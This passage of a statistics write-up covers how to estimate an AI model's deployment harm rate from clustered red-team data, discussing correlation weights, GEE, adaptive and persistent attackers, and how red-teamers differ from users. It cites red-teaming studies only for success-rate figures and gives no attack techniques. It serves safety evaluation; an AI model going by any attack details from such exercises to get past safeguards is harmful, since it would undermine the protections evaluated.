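Fixing this with a better model of the covariance requires estimating both the variance at each input and the correlation between each pair of inputs. A forest also has to refit its weights in every tree, which is slow with a general covariance matrix. For their simple weights, Young and Bühlmann's method runs in time roughly proportional to the amount of data, whereas earlier clustered forests took time proportional to the cube of the number of leaves. Yes/no labels make the variance easier to estimate, because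 it equals m(1 − m), where m is the harm rate.

### The sandwich loss

Choosing weights by the estimated variance of the final answer comes from earlier work on regression. Young and Shah (2024), in *Sandwich Boosting for Accurate Estimation in Partially Linear Models for Grouped Data*, considered studies that estimate one coefficient, such as a treatment effect, from grouped data. Analysts usually get the weights by fitting a model of the covariance and inverting it. They fit the model by maximum likelihood or by generalised estimating equations (GEE), which match it to the observed products of residuals. Both methods lead to the best weights if the covariance model is right.

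When the model is wrong, the best-fitting covariance may not give the most precise coefficient. Young and Shah instead choose the weights that minimise the coefficient's estimated variance. They call this the sandwich loss, after the sandwich formula for the variance, which places a matrix built from residuals between two copies of another matrix. Young and Bühlmann's loss applies the same idea to a curve averaged over Q.

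One of Young and Shah's examples has no clusters. The true standard deviation is a smooth S-shaped function of an input, and the analyst approximates it with a step function. In some versions, weights from maximum likelihood or GEE made the variance of the coefficient almost 80% higher than using no weights. The table compares the methods in one version. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

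| Method | Error in the coefficient | Error in the estimated standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GEE | 4.47 | 0.63 |
| Maximum likelihood | 6.82 | 0.87 |
| Sandwich loss | 4.10 | 1.10 |

The sandwich loss gave the best estimate of the coefficient even though it described the noise worst. In another example, the groups had correlated errors and the working model was slightly too simple. Any working correlation between 0.1 and 0.8 would have given a more precise estimate of the coefficient than the correlations that maximum likelihood and GEE selected.

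Young and Shah (2024), in *Sandwich regression for accurate and robust estimation*, extended the method to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression for yes/no outcomes. They also showed that standard model selection can favour a model that gives less precise estimates. They fitted six covariance models to simulated groups of 50 results with equal variances and ranked them by the Akaike information criterion, a common measure of fit that penalises complexity. The lowest-ranked model estimated the coefficient most precisely, with a scaled error of 3.51, while the top-ranked model had the second-largest error, 3.95.

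They also proved that, for independent data and a correctly specified linear mean, maximum likelihood and GEE can choose weights that are arbitrarily worse than the best weights in the set they choose from. This can happen even when the data are almost indistinguishable from data with equal variances. A linear coefficient is estimated using results from every input, so wrong variances can make the estimate worse even without correlation. A leaf average doesn't have this problem unless correlation weights bring in results from outside the leaf.

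## Choosing correlation weights for a single harm rate

Young and Bühlmann choose λ to minimise V_Q(λ), which averages the variances of the leaf values over the target. An evaluator who reports one harm rate cares instead about the variance of the average. The two differ because errors in the leaf values are correlated. If the test draws skilled attackers, the estimated rates for topics A and B will both tend to be too high, and these errors add up in the overall rate, but V_Q omits this effect because it includes only the variance of each leaf value separately.

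Young and Bühlmann prove that a forest's curve, averaged over Q, is approximately normally distributed around the true average in large samples, but they do not work out which λ is best for that average. The calculation below adapts the algebra in their proof to find the best λ for fixed topics. The figures in this section come from that calculation unless a source is named.

### Two prompts per attacker

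Suppose each of I attackers writes two prompts, with topics drawn independently from P. The labels of an attacker's two prompts have correlation ρ, and the evaluator fits a separate harm rate for each topic using correlation weights with parameter λ. Let ε be a label minus its true rate, and let ε′ be the same difference for the attacker's other prompt.

In large samples, the error in the fitted rate for topic t is the average, over all 2I results, of two terms:

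(ε − λε′)/P(t), counted only for results on topic t

λε, counted for every result

The first term is the adjusted label from the previous section. The second term appears because the fit calculates the partner's residual using an estimated rate, which has its own error.

The error in the overall rate is the sum of these errors, each multiplied by the topic's share of deployment, Q(t). Since w = Q/P, each result contributes w(ε − λε′) + λε. Prompt 1's own label therefore appears with weight w₁ from its own term, −λw₂ from its partner's term and λ from the correction, which gives a total of

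w₁ − λ(w₂ − 1)

The partner's target weight averages 1, so prompt 1's expected weight is still w₁. The correlation weights therefore leave the expected mixture of topics unchanged and affect only the variance, as long as the partner's topic adds no information about prompt 1's label beyond what prompt 1's own topic provides.

Squaring the weighted errors and taking expectations gives

variance = (1/2I) × { E[w²σ²] + ρ(E[wσ])² − 2λρE[w(w−1)σ]E[σ] + λ²D }

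where D = E[(w−1)²]E[σ²] + ρ(E[(w−1)σ])²

The first two terms are the earlier variance formula for clusters of two, and the terms in λ have the same roles as in the formula for a single input. The variance is smallest when

λ = ρE[w(w−1)σ]E[σ] / D

If the test and target distributions are the same, every w is 1 and prompt 1's weight is 1 for any λ. λ then does not affect the overall rate, although it still affects the separate topic rates. If σ is the same for every prompt, the formula reduces to λ = ρ, whatever the target. In other cases the best λ generally depends on Q.

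The problem described by the theorem can therefore also occur with a single average. When harm scores are continuous, and very noisy on some inputs but precise on others, a λ suited to a target with noisy scores can multiply the variance of the average over a target with precise scores by an arbitrarily large factor. Yes/no labels limit this increase, as shown below.

### The invented example with random pairs

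Suppose 500 attackers write two prompts each, and each prompt's topic is random, with an 80% chance of being A. The harm rates are still 20% and 2%, and ρ is 0.2. The best λ is about 0.07 for the deployment target, which is 98% B, and would be about 0.21 for a target that is 99% A. The table shows how the variance changes compared with ignoring the correlation.

| λ | Target 98% B | Target 99% A |
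|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | −2.7% | −0.3% |
| 0.20 (the true ρ) | +5.8% | −0.6% |
| 0.21 | +7.2% | −0.6% |

Setting λ to the true value of ρ gives a worse estimate for the deployment target than ignoring the correlation, but the differences are small. The standard error is 0.99 percentage points with λ = 0, 0.98 with the best λ and 1.02 with λ = 0.2.

The weights on individual results show where the extra variance comes from. The last row uses variance-scaled weights, which are computed from the inverse of the true covariance matrix and so account for the different noise on each topic. Under this weighting, prompt 1's weight is w₁ − ρ(w₂σ₂ − E[wσ])/σ₁.

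| Weights | A, partner A | A, partner B | B, partner A | B, partner B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target weights only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| λ = 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.25 | 4.97 | 4.63 |
| λ = 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.76 | 5.10 | 4.12 |
| Variance-scaled, ρ = 0.2 | 0.09 | −0.25 | 5.09 | 4.13 |

The negative weights come from subtracting part of the partner's residual. Labels have a standard deviation of 0.4 on A and 0.14 on B, so a B estimate should be adjusted by 0.2 × 0.14/0.4 = 0.07 times the A residual, and adjusting by 0.2 times is too much. The variance-scaled weights match the λ = 0.07 row for A labels and the λ = 0.20 row for B labels, which no single λ can do.

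Even these weights lower the variance by only 3.0%, and no other linear unbiased estimate of the topic rates has a lower variance, by the Gauss–Markov theorem. For pairs, the largest possible reduction is a fraction ρ² of the variance, or 4% when ρ is 0.2.

The choice of λ matters more when clusters are larger. Suppose 40 attackers write 25 prompts each, again with random topics. The best λ for the deployment target falls to about 0.02, because the fit can now use the residuals of 24 other prompts by the same attacker for each prompt. Compared with target weights alone, that λ lowers the variance by 6.3%, variance-scaled weights lower it by 6.4%, and λ = 0.2 raises it by 9%. The standard error is 1.40 points with target weights alone and ranges from 1.35 to 1.46 points across the other choices.

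### Why yes/no labels have unequal noise

Harm labels almost always have the unequal noise that Theorem 2 depends on. A label's variance is p(1 − p), where p is the input's harm rate, so two inputs with different harm rates have different variances unless the rates add up to 100%. If a test needs target weights, harm rates usually differ between kinds of input, so the noise is usually unequal.

The same formula supplies the remedy, because the evaluator can use the estimated harm rates to scale the weights. GEE does this as standard for yes/no outcomes. In the notation of Young and Shah, the weights for a cluster are

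A^(−1/2) × (working correlation matrix)^(−1) × A^(−1/2)

where A is a diagonal matrix of the variances p(1 − p). With a separate rate for each topic and the same working correlation for every pair, this gives the variance-scaled weights above. The best working correlation is then ρ itself for every target, if ρ really is the same for every pair.

### Limits on the correlation

For yes/no labels, the harm rates limit the possible correlations. If A prompts are harmful 20% of the time and B prompts 2% of the time, an A prompt and a B prompt from the same attacker can both be harmful at most 2% of the time. If they were independent, both would be harmful 0.4% of the time, so the covariance is at most 0.016. Dividing by the product of the standard deviations, 0.4 × 0.14, gives a maximum correlation of about 0.29.

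In general, for harm rates a and b with a smaller than b,

maximum correlation = √{ [a/(1 − a)] / [b/(1 − b)] }

which is the square root of the ratio of the odds. A finance paper, *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026), gives a proof. The correlation is highest when a single random number decides both outcomes, so that the less likely event happens only when the more likely one does. There is also a lower limit, which is −0.07 for rates of 20% and 2%.

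A simple population of attackers reaches the upper limit. One attacker in 15 succeeds on every A prompt and 30% of B prompts, while the others succeed on 14% of A prompts and never on B. The average success rates are 20% on A and 2% on B, and any two labels from the same attacker have a correlation of 0.29. This example works for clusters of any size.

These limits bound how much a badly chosen λ can increase the variance. In the previous section, using the λ for a noisy target on a quiet one multiplied the variance of the curve by roughly 1 + ρ²η²/2, where η is the ratio of the two standard deviations. The theorem assumes normally distributed labels, so η can grow while ρ stays fixed, and this factor can be arbitrarily large. With yes/no labels, a larger η forces a smaller ρ, and the product ρη stays below 1. For pairs, with half the test inputs of each kind, the factor therefore stays below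 1.5. It approaches 1.5 only when both rates are small and one is far smaller than the other. With rates of 20% and 2% and the highest possible correlation, the exact formula gives 1.24.

The cap of 1.5 depends on the even split. If nearly all the test inputs are noisy, the limit for pairs rises towards 2. Larger clusters also allow a larger penalty. With the example's 80:20 mix and a correlation of 0.29, a λ tuned to topic A multiplies the variance of estimates for topic B by 1.28 in pairs, 1.70 in clusters of five and 1.96 in clusters of ten. These figures assume that a tree divides each topic into many small leaves. The penalty can grow without limit as clusters get larger and harms get rarer.

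For the single rate in pairs, an evaluator who tuned λ to the 99% A target and then used it for the 98% B target would get a variance 22% above the minimum and 15% above the variance with target weights alone.

### When one correlation cannot fit every pair

The same limits are a problem for weights that assume one correlation for all pairs. Suppose attackers' results on similar prompts had a correlation of 0.74, the value Qiu found between variants of one maths template. An A prompt with a 20% harm rate could have that correlation only with a prompt whose rate is at least 12%. A and B labels therefore cannot have a correlation of 0.74, although two B labels can.

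Trial designers face this problem when they simulate yes/no outcomes. *Designing an exploratory phase 2b platform trial in NASH*, about a liver disease trial, notes that assuming the same correlation for every treatment can produce valid probabilities for some treatments and invalid ones for others. In larger clusters, the correlations may be impossible even if every pair satisfies the limit. Fontana and Semeraro (2017), in *Characterization of multivariate Bernoulli distributions with given margins*, test whether rates and correlations can occur together by checking whether a system of linear equations has a solution with no negative probabilities. If they cannot, the analyst can look for the nearest set of correlations that can. Chaganty and Joe (2006), in *Range of correlation matrices for dependent Bernoulli random variables*, give correlation matrices that no set of yes/no variables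 can have, whatever their rates.

An impossible working correlation does not make the estimate invalid. Chaganty and Joe (2004) point out in *Efficiency of generalized estimating equations for binary responses* that the working correlation in GEE generally cannot be the true correlation of yes/no data, and that analysts should treat it as a way to set weights. They found that the best constant choice is roughly the average of the true correlations over the data, and that a simple rule for choosing it can replace a formal estimate.

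That advice suits red-team data, where ρ is hard to estimate. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* simulated clustered yes/no outcomes and found that every method it compared tended to underestimate the correlation. Two of them did so especially badly when there were only 20 clusters and events were rare. *On The Violation Of Bounds For The Correlation* (Shults, Sun and colleagues, 2006) covers correlation estimates that fall outside the possible range and proposes a correction for minor violations.

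Underestimating λ is safer than overestimating it. As with the curve, correlation weights help only if λ is less than twice its best value, or below 0.14 in the example with random pairs. Half the best value would still give three quarters of the possible gain, but three times the best value would make the harm rate estimate considerably worse.

### When every attacker writes the same mixture

In the original invented data, every attacker wrote 20 prompts on A and 5 on B, so correlation weights have no effect on the estimate.

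To see why, let Ȳᵢ be the pair of harm rates, one for each topic, that attacker i achieved. With the same correlation weight for every pair, the fitted rates solve

Σ H(Ȳᵢ − fitted rates) = 0

where the sum runs over attackers. The matrix H depends on λ and on how many prompts the attacker wrote on each topic. Since every attacker wrote the same numbers, H is the same in every term and cancels. The fitted rates are the plain averages of the attackers' rates, 20% and 2%, so the overall estimate is 2.36% for every λ. Variance-scaled weights cancel in the same way.

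The cancellation also means the plain estimate is already the best linear unbiased one, since weights built from the true covariance would give the same estimate. The correlation still affects its standard error.

Balancing the design reduces the standard error here at least as much as the best weights could. With random topics and 25 prompts per attacker, ideal weights reduce it from 1.40 points to 1.35. Giving every attacker the same mix of topics reduces it to 1.34 and doesn't require knowing ρ. An evaluator who can still assign prompts should therefore balance the test before choosing weights. In an automated test, the evaluator might generate the same number of paraphrases in each category from every seed.

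Balance requires every attacker to have the same mixture of X. If the evaluator weights by topic and language, and attackers wrote the same number of prompts on each topic but in different languages, their mixtures differ and λ matters again.

### Attackers who write different numbers of prompts

Unequal cluster sizes make correlation weights more useful. Suppose every prompt is on the same topic, so that all labels are equally noisy. The weight on each of an attacker's n results is then proportional to

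1 / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

With λ = 0, every prompt counts equally. With λ = 1, every attacker counts equally. The best choice is λ = ρ.

Suppose 40 attackers write 200 prompts on topic B. Four of them write 41 each, and the other 36 write one each. The true rate is 2% and ρ is 0.2.

| λ | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0 (equal weight per prompt) | 2.72 |
| 0.07 | 2.08 |
| 0.20 (the true ρ) | 1.90 |
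| 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 (equal weight per attacker) | 2.13 |

The best weights halve the variance, and even a poor guess at ρ gives most of that reduction. Real data can be just as lopsided. About 50 workers wrote most of the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected. If ρ were 0.2, all the attacks were on one topic, and workers within each group (those 50 or so and the rest) wrote equal numbers of attacks, weighting every attack equally would give an effective sample size of about 380, while the best correlation weights would give about 1,450.

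Here λ matters even without covariate shift, because it sets each attacker's weight. With several topics, it also controls how much the fit subtracts for partners' residuals, and the best value for one purpose may be wrong for the other. In the examples above, λ = 0.2 was right for unequal sizes but too high for mixed topics. Variance-scaled weights avoid this conflict because ρ is the right value for both purposes.

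These gains assume that the number of prompts is unrelated to skill. If it is related, the weights also move the estimate itself.

Such a move can be large. In *Correlation structure and variable selection in generalized estimating equations*, Nikoloulopoulos (2015) analysed yes/no outcomes from a depression treatment study in which patients had up to eight weekly measurements and some left early. The estimated treatment effect was −0.54 (standard error 0.21) with no correlation weights, −0.31 (0.19) with the same working correlation for every pair of measurements, and −0.53 (0.20) with a correlation that faded over time. The second estimate is not statistically significant. Nikoloulopoulos takes this as evidence that the choice of correlation structure matters. It may also mean that the model for the average is wrong, or that patients who left early differed from those who stayed, since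 otherwise all three methods would estimate the same effect.

### Four ways to set the weights

An evaluator with clustered red-team data and a known target has four main options.

| Option | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Target weights alone, with cluster-robust standard errors | Balanced tests, few harmful responses, or attackers who choose their own topics | A larger variance than necessary if cluster sizes are very unequal |
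| Variance-scaled correlation weights | Unequal clusters, with sizes and topics unrelated to skill | Bias if sizes or topics are related to skill |
| λ tuned to the target | Many clusters and harms, with a correlation that varies in unknown ways | Choosing λ from noise |
| A mixed model averaged over Q | Sparse topics, or attackers crossed with seeds | A wrong model of how skill varies |

Target weights alone are the best default. Unlike correlation weights, they need no assumption about how an attacker's prompts relate to one another. The best correlation weights would have reduced the standard error by less than 4% in the examples without extreme cluster sizes, and would have changed nothing in the original data. Target weights alone are also safer if labels within a cluster are negatively correlated, which could happen if each attacker stopped after one success. *GEE analysis of negatively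 correlated binary responses* (2000) found that common software could give unreliable results in such cases, and that ignoring the correlation in the weights and using robust standard errors was more trustworthy.

Variance-scaled weights are worth using when a few attackers wrote most of the prompts. The evaluator can apply them with ordinary GEE software, using one indicator for each topic, and then average the fitted topic rates using the deployment shares. The fit should not include the target weights, because averaging by deployment share already adjusts for the topic mix. Fixing a moderate working correlation in advance, perhaps from an earlier test of the same kind, avoids estimating ρ from a handful of harms. The evaluator should still use cluster-robust standard errors and compare the result with the estimate from target weights alone. A gap much larger than chance would explain suggests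 that attackers' skill is related to how many prompts they wrote or which topics they covered.

Tuning λ to the target is meant for correlation patterns that a simple working model cannot match. The criterion should be the variance of the overall rate, not V_Q. Young and Shah's sandwich regression allows this because the analyst can apply the sandwich loss to any combination cᵀβ of the coefficients β. If the coefficients are topic rates and c contains the deployment shares, cᵀβ is the harm rate over Q. The method can also use variance-scaled weights, so that λ only has to correct for errors in the correlation pattern.

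Young and Shah tested sandwich regression on simulated yes/no outcomes in clusters of 20. The correlation was −0.07 between neighbouring results, 0.41 between results two places apart, and lower but positive at longer distances. The working model wrongly assumed that the correlation changed by a constant factor with each step. GEE and maximum likelihood both gave larger errors than ignoring the correlation, even though their weights allowed for the unequal variances, while sandwich regression did substantially better. When the working model was right, the methods performed about equally well in moderately sized samples.

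The estimated variance used to choose λ is noisy, especially when topic B has only four harmful responses, as in the invented data. Choosing the λ with the lowest estimated variance also makes the final standard error too small. To allow for this, Young and Shah leave out one cluster at a time and update λ each time. An evaluator who uses a bootstrap should likewise retune λ in every resample.

A mixed model describes the differences between attackers explicitly. A common version gives each topic a baseline αₜ and each attacker a skill b, and sets

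log-odds of harm = αₜ + b

with b normally distributed across attackers. It can include a second effect for seed prompts, and it can borrow information across topics if their baselines have a shared distribution. Both features help when the table of attackers and topics has many empty cells.

The evaluator then has to average over attackers as well as topics. Setting b to zero gives the rate for a typical attacker, which can be far below the average rate. If b has a standard deviation of 2 and the average harm rate on topic B is 2%, the typical attacker's rate is only about 0.4%. The right estimate is

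Σ Q(t) × (average over b of the harm rate implied by αₜ + b)

The result depends on the assumed distribution of b, particularly for rare harms, which come mostly from its upper tail. In the invented population with 9% experts, non-experts never succeed on B, so a normal distribution would describe that population badly. The model also assumes that skill shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every topic.

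A mixed model also does not guarantee much extra precision. Young and Shah reanalysed an experiment on competition and prices with 1,926 observations from 72 markets. Compared with the unweighted estimate, a mixed model lowered the estimated variance by 4.6%, GEE raised it by 2.7% and sandwich regression lowered it by 18.4%, all with the same family of weights. The outcome was the logarithm of a price. For harm labels, the stronger reason to use a mixed model is that it can handle sparse and crossed data.

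## When attackers adapt, or differ from users

A poor choice of λ costs only precision. The problems below bias the estimate itself, and no standard error reveals them.

### Prompts that depend on earlier results

Correlation weights cause no bias if a prompt's expected label depends only on its own input, and not on the attacker's other inputs:

E[Yij | all inputs in cluster i] = E[Yij | Xij] = m(Xij)

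Young and Bühlmann build this condition into their definition of the curve. Margaret Pepe and Garnet Anderson warned in 1994 that the condition matters for GEE too. They showed that a wrong working correlation can cause bias unless the condition holds or the analyst sets the working correlation to zero. Analysts had tended to assume that a wrong working correlation only reduces precision.

*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) sets out the algebra for two observations per person. The fit multiplies each residual by its own input, weighted by the diagonal entries of the weight matrix, and by the other observation's input, weighted by the off-diagonal entries. The products with a residual's own input average zero by the definition of m, but the products with the other observation's input, called cross-terms, average zero only under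 Pepe and Anderson's condition. Setting λ = 0 removes the cross-terms.

Pan, Louis and Connett (2000), in *A Note on Marginal Linear Regression with Correlated Response Data*, explained that this surprises people because textbooks teach that generalised least squares is unbiased, a result that assumes the inputs are fixed in advance. That assumption fails when a red-teamer reads the model's last response before writing the next prompt.

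People reuse attacks that work. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack each other's language-model guards and can read every attack against their own. When an attack broke a player's defence, the player used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for similar attacks that were circulating but had never reached them. Players rarely reused attacks that narrowly failed. Because these players copied other people's successes, the study is only indirect evidence about how red-teamers treat their own. The finding also suggests a further problem for red teams that share a chat channel, since attackers who copy one another are not independent clusters.

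Suppose 10,000 equally skilled attackers write two prompts each, and half start on topic A and half on topic B. Attackers stay on the same topic if their first prompt succeeds and switch if it fails. The chance of harm is always 20% on A and 2% on B.

| First prompt | First response | Attackers | Second prompt | Harmful second responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful | 1,000 | A | 200 |
| A | Harmless | 4,000 | B | 80 |
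| B | Harmful | 100 | B | 2 |
| B | Harmless | 4,900 | A | 980 |

Simple counting still gives the right rates: 20% for prompts on A (2,180 harmful responses to 10,900 prompts) and 2% for prompts on B (182 to 9,100). But the condition fails completely, because the response to a first prompt on A was always harmful if the second prompt was also on A and never harmful if the second was on B.

When the topic rates are fitted with λ = 0.2, the 4,000 B prompts that followed a failure on A each have a partner with a residual of −0.2, so the fit raises each of their labels by 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percentage points. Successes on A don't offset this by lowering other B labels, because the attackers who succeeded on A never wrote a B prompt. The increase would make sense if there were a matching offset and if a failure on A were a sign of a weak attacker.

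| Weights | Rate on A | Rate on B | Deployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target weights alone | 20.0% | 2.0% | 2.36% |
| Variance-scaled, working correlation 0.2 | 19.1% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| λ = 0.2 | 18.9% | 3.3% | 3.6% |

The labels in this example are uncorrelated, so estimating λ from the residuals would give a value near zero and avoid the bias. Fixing a moderate working correlation in advance is sensible when prompts are assigned, but it risks this bias when attackers choose their prompts as they go.

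The problem is worse when attackers really differ in skill. In the earlier population, about 9% of attackers are experts and ρ really is 0.2. If everyone follows the same switching rule, the deployment estimate with λ = 0.2 settles at 3.5%, while the true rate is 2.36%. Target weights alone give 2.0%, which is closer but no longer correct, because experts who succeed on A stay there and weaker attackers write most of the second prompts on B. Dropping the cross-terms is therefore safer, but it cannot correct for a change in who writes about what. The first prompts alone give 2.36%, because attackers wrote them before seeing any results.

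A mixed model can sometimes recover the right rate from all the prompts. Qian, Klasnja and Murphy (2019), in *Linear mixed models with endogenous covariates*, proved that standard software remains valid if the next input depends on a person's hidden traits only through the inputs and outcomes already recorded. The switching rule meets this condition because attackers respond only to their last result. The proof is for continuous outcomes, but its main step also works for yes/no labels. That step splits the likelihood into a part for the choice of inputs and a part for the outcomes. The evaluator would then average the fitted rates over the whole population of attackers.

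The requirement fails if an expert moves to medication prompts because she knows a trick she has not yet tried. When Qian and colleagues simulated inputs that depended directly on the hidden trait, 95% intervals for one coefficient covered the truth 73% of the time with 30 people and 36% with 200, because the extra people narrowed the intervals around a biased value. The model for the correlation must also be right. *Bayesian modeling of the covariance structure for irregular longitudinal data* makes this point about medical studies that measure sicker patients more often, where a wrong covariance biases the estimated averages themselves.

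If the logs record the order of the prompts, the evaluator can easily check for adaptation by regressing each label on the topic of its prompt and the topic of the attacker's next prompt. If the next topic helps to predict the label, the condition has failed. The evaluator can also refit with several values of λ. In the example with equal skill, the deployment estimate rises from 2.4% to 3.0% to 3.6% as λ goes from 0 to 0.1 to 0.2. Without adaptation, the estimate should change only by chance.

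As a sensitivity analysis, the evaluator can estimate the harm rate using only the attackers' first prompts, then their first five, and so on, and see whether the estimate drifts. Forty first prompts are far too few to measure a 2% rate, so with a small team it is better to prevent the problem by assigning topics in a random order. Attackers may still improve their wording within a topic, which a plot of harm rate against attempt number would show.

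### Attackers who stop, and attackers who carry on

In some toxicology experiments, the animals most sensitive to a chemical have smaller litters and more pups with birth defects. The defect rate averaged over pups then differs from the rate averaged over litters. Statisticians call this informative cluster size. In *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014) define a cluster's size N as informative if the expected outcome for a randomly chosen member, given that member's inputs, still depends on N.

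We can estimate the harm rate across all prompts in the test by weighting every prompt equally, or the rate for a typical prompt from a typical attacker by weighting every attacker equally. Hoffman and colleagues (2001) estimated the second rate by repeatedly drawing one member from each cluster. Williamson and colleagues (2003) showed that weighting each member by 1/N, where N is the size of its cluster, estimates the same rate with less computing.

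Suppose that 40 attackers all write prompts on one topic. Four of them write 100 prompts each and succeed 10% of the time, while the other 36 write 10 each and succeed 1% of the time. The expected rate is 5.7% per prompt and 1.9% per attacker. Correlation weights with λ = 0.2 give 2.2%, which is neither the average over prompts nor the average over attackers. This is why Seaman and colleagues advise against a nonzero working correlation when cluster size is informative.

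In some tests, the attackers who make the most attempts might instead be the least effective. Ganguli and colleagues noted that crowdworkers could earn more by completing tasks quickly, which encouraged them to reuse templates with little thought about whether the attacks would work.

Stopping rules cause a different problem. Suppose half the attackers have a 50% chance of success on each attempt and the other half have a 5% chance, so the average across attackers is 27.5%. Each attacker plans ten attempts but stops after the first success.

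| Method | Expected rate in a large test |
|---|---|
| Equal weight per prompt | 14% |
| Equal weight per attacker | 41% |
| First attempts only | 27.5% |

The skilled attackers make two attempts on average and the others make eight, so pooling the attempts gives the weaker group four times the influence. Averaging the attackers' own success rates instead overestimates the success rate, because attackers stop once they succeed, and one who succeeds on the first try scores 100%. This happens even when attackers are equally skilled. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, pooling would give the correct 5%, but averaging the attackers' rates would give 13%.

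So weighting by 1/N does not solve this problem. In a companion paper, *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014) distinguish the observed clusters from the complete clusters that would exist if nothing were missing. The 41% correctly describes the observed clusters, but an evaluator would normally want the rate over all ten planned attempts. For patients who have died, the complete cluster may be meaningless, since there is no later health to measure. A planned prompt that was never written is easier to interpret, because the attacker could have written it.

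One standard remedy for dropout gives extra weight to people who stayed but resemble those who left. It cannot work if everyone stops after a success, because nobody who succeeded remains to receive the extra weight. If only some attackers stop, the remedy can work, but not in combination with correlation weights. Tchetgen Tchetgen, Glymour and colleagues (2012), in *A Cautionary Note on Specification of the Correlation Structure in Inverse-Probability-Weighted Estimation*, proved that the combination is generally biased when dropout depends on earlier outcomes, even if the working correlation is correct. In their reanalysis of a study of ageing, the estimated ten-year decline in never-smokers' cognitive scores was 0.82 standard units with a working correlation and 0.64 without one.

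*IH-Challenge* shows how much persistence can matter. Red-teamers averaged 33 attempts per task against GPT-5-Mini, and succeeded on 36.2% of tasks but only 1.5% of attempts. Against a version trained to resist, they averaged 52 attempts per task, and succeeded on 11.7% of tasks and 0.4% of attempts. If each task ended with at most one success, pooling all the attempts would give success rates of about 1.1% and 0.2%. The published rates per attempt are higher, perhaps because they average over tasks. Training cut the rate per task by a factor of about three and the estimated pooled rate by a factor of about five. The pooled rate fell more partly because red-teamers made more attempts per task against the trained model.

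The simplest way to check whether cluster size is informative, meaning that harm rates vary with the number of prompts an attacker wrote, is to compare the per-prompt and per-attacker estimates. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* similarly compares effects averaged over participants and over clusters in TRIGGER, a medical trial. Researchers seldom run this check. According to *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials*, 37 of the trials it reviewed (51%) used methods that assume cluster size is uninformative, and only one added an analysis that avoids the assumption. With 40 attackers, a small gap between the two estimates is only weak evidence that cluster size is uninformative.

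Weighting attackers equally as a precaution can also make the estimate less efficient. Seaman and colleagues calculate that if half the clusters have one member, half have four, and all labels are independent, this weighting is 0.64 times as efficient as weighting members equally. Adding the cluster size, N, to the regression is risky because under a stopping rule, N depends on whether the attacker succeeds.

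If attackers stopped early, the evaluator can test how much the missing attempts could change the estimate. In the stopping example, attackers made about five of their ten planned attempts. Treating all the missing attempts as harmless gives an estimate of 7%, and treating them all as harmful gives 57%. Narrower assumptions, such as giving each missing attempt between half and twice the success rate on first attempts, would give a more useful range. Requiring attackers to complete a fixed number of attempts, regardless of the results, would prevent this gap in the data.

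### Attackers are not users

Matching the topics does not match the people. Let U stand for skill, persistence or anything else about the person that affects harm and is missing from X. The deployment rate is then

R(Q) = Σ Q(x) Σ Q(u | x) m(x, u)

where the outer sum covers inputs and the inner one covers kinds of people. Target weights based on topic correct Q(x) but leave the attackers' mixture of people, P(u | x), in place of the users' mixture.

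That mixture can be very different. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's test of a defence against jailbreaks, reports that most of the recruited red-teamers had jailbroken models before, and that some were full-time bug-bounty hunters. In the invented population with experts, if users send the same mixture of topics whatever their skill, the deployment rate depends on the share of experts among them as follows.

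| Experts among users | Deployment harm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.29% |
| 1% | 0.51% |
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 9.3% (as among attackers) | 2.36% |
| 20% | 4.8% |

Red-teamers, unlike users, also receive instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, rewrote instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and had one language model use them to write 22,500 attacks on five other models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to higher success rates than descriptions in between. The examples and definitions came mainly from the five original templates, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. Still, the chance of harm on a topic evidently depends on what the attackers were told.

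The intracluster correlation gives an idea of how large this bias could be. If ρ comes from differences between attackers, then each attacker has a personal harm rate over the deployment topics, and those rates have a standard deviation of

√ρ × E[wσ]

which is √0.2 × 0.1452, or 6.5 percentage points, in the invented data. Let v be the weight that each kind of attacker would need to make the group resemble users, scaled to average 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, leaving out v shifts the estimate by at most 6.5 points times the standard deviation of v. If 1% of users are experts, that standard deviation is 0.285 and the limit is 1.85 points, exactly the difference between 2.36% and 0.51%. A high ρ is therefore a warning about bias as well as variance, because it means that the choice of attackers matters. The limit does not cover kinds of users who have no counterpart among the attackers.

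An evaluator who records U can weight each cluster by v(u) = Q(u)/P(u). Each result from an attacker is then weighted by that attacker's v times the prompt's target weight, which now compares users and attackers of the same kind. Statisticians face the same task when they apply the results of a trial in schools or hospitals to new places. They need to measure the relevant characteristics of the clusters in both populations. Among clusters with the same characteristics, outcomes must be as likely in the new places as in the trial. Every kind of cluster in the new population must also have had some chance of entering the trial.

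Forty attackers are too few for much adjustment for differences between attackers and users. Suppose 95% of users have never tried to jailbreak a model, but only 2 of the 40 attackers are beginners. Each beginner gets a weight of 19, everyone else gets about 0.05, and Kish's formula gives an effective sample of 2.2 attackers. With the original design, the estimate would depend mostly on ten B prompts from two people. A model that adjusts for several characteristics at once would be fitted to data from only 40 people, however many prompts they wrote. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* had only 20 participants. The evaluator also has to know Q(u), and few companies are likely to know how many of their users are skilled at jailbreaking.

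Comparing experienced and inexperienced attackers on the same topic is a rough check of whether topic weights are enough. A clear difference shows that they aren't, but with only two inexperienced attackers, finding no difference is almost no evidence that they are.

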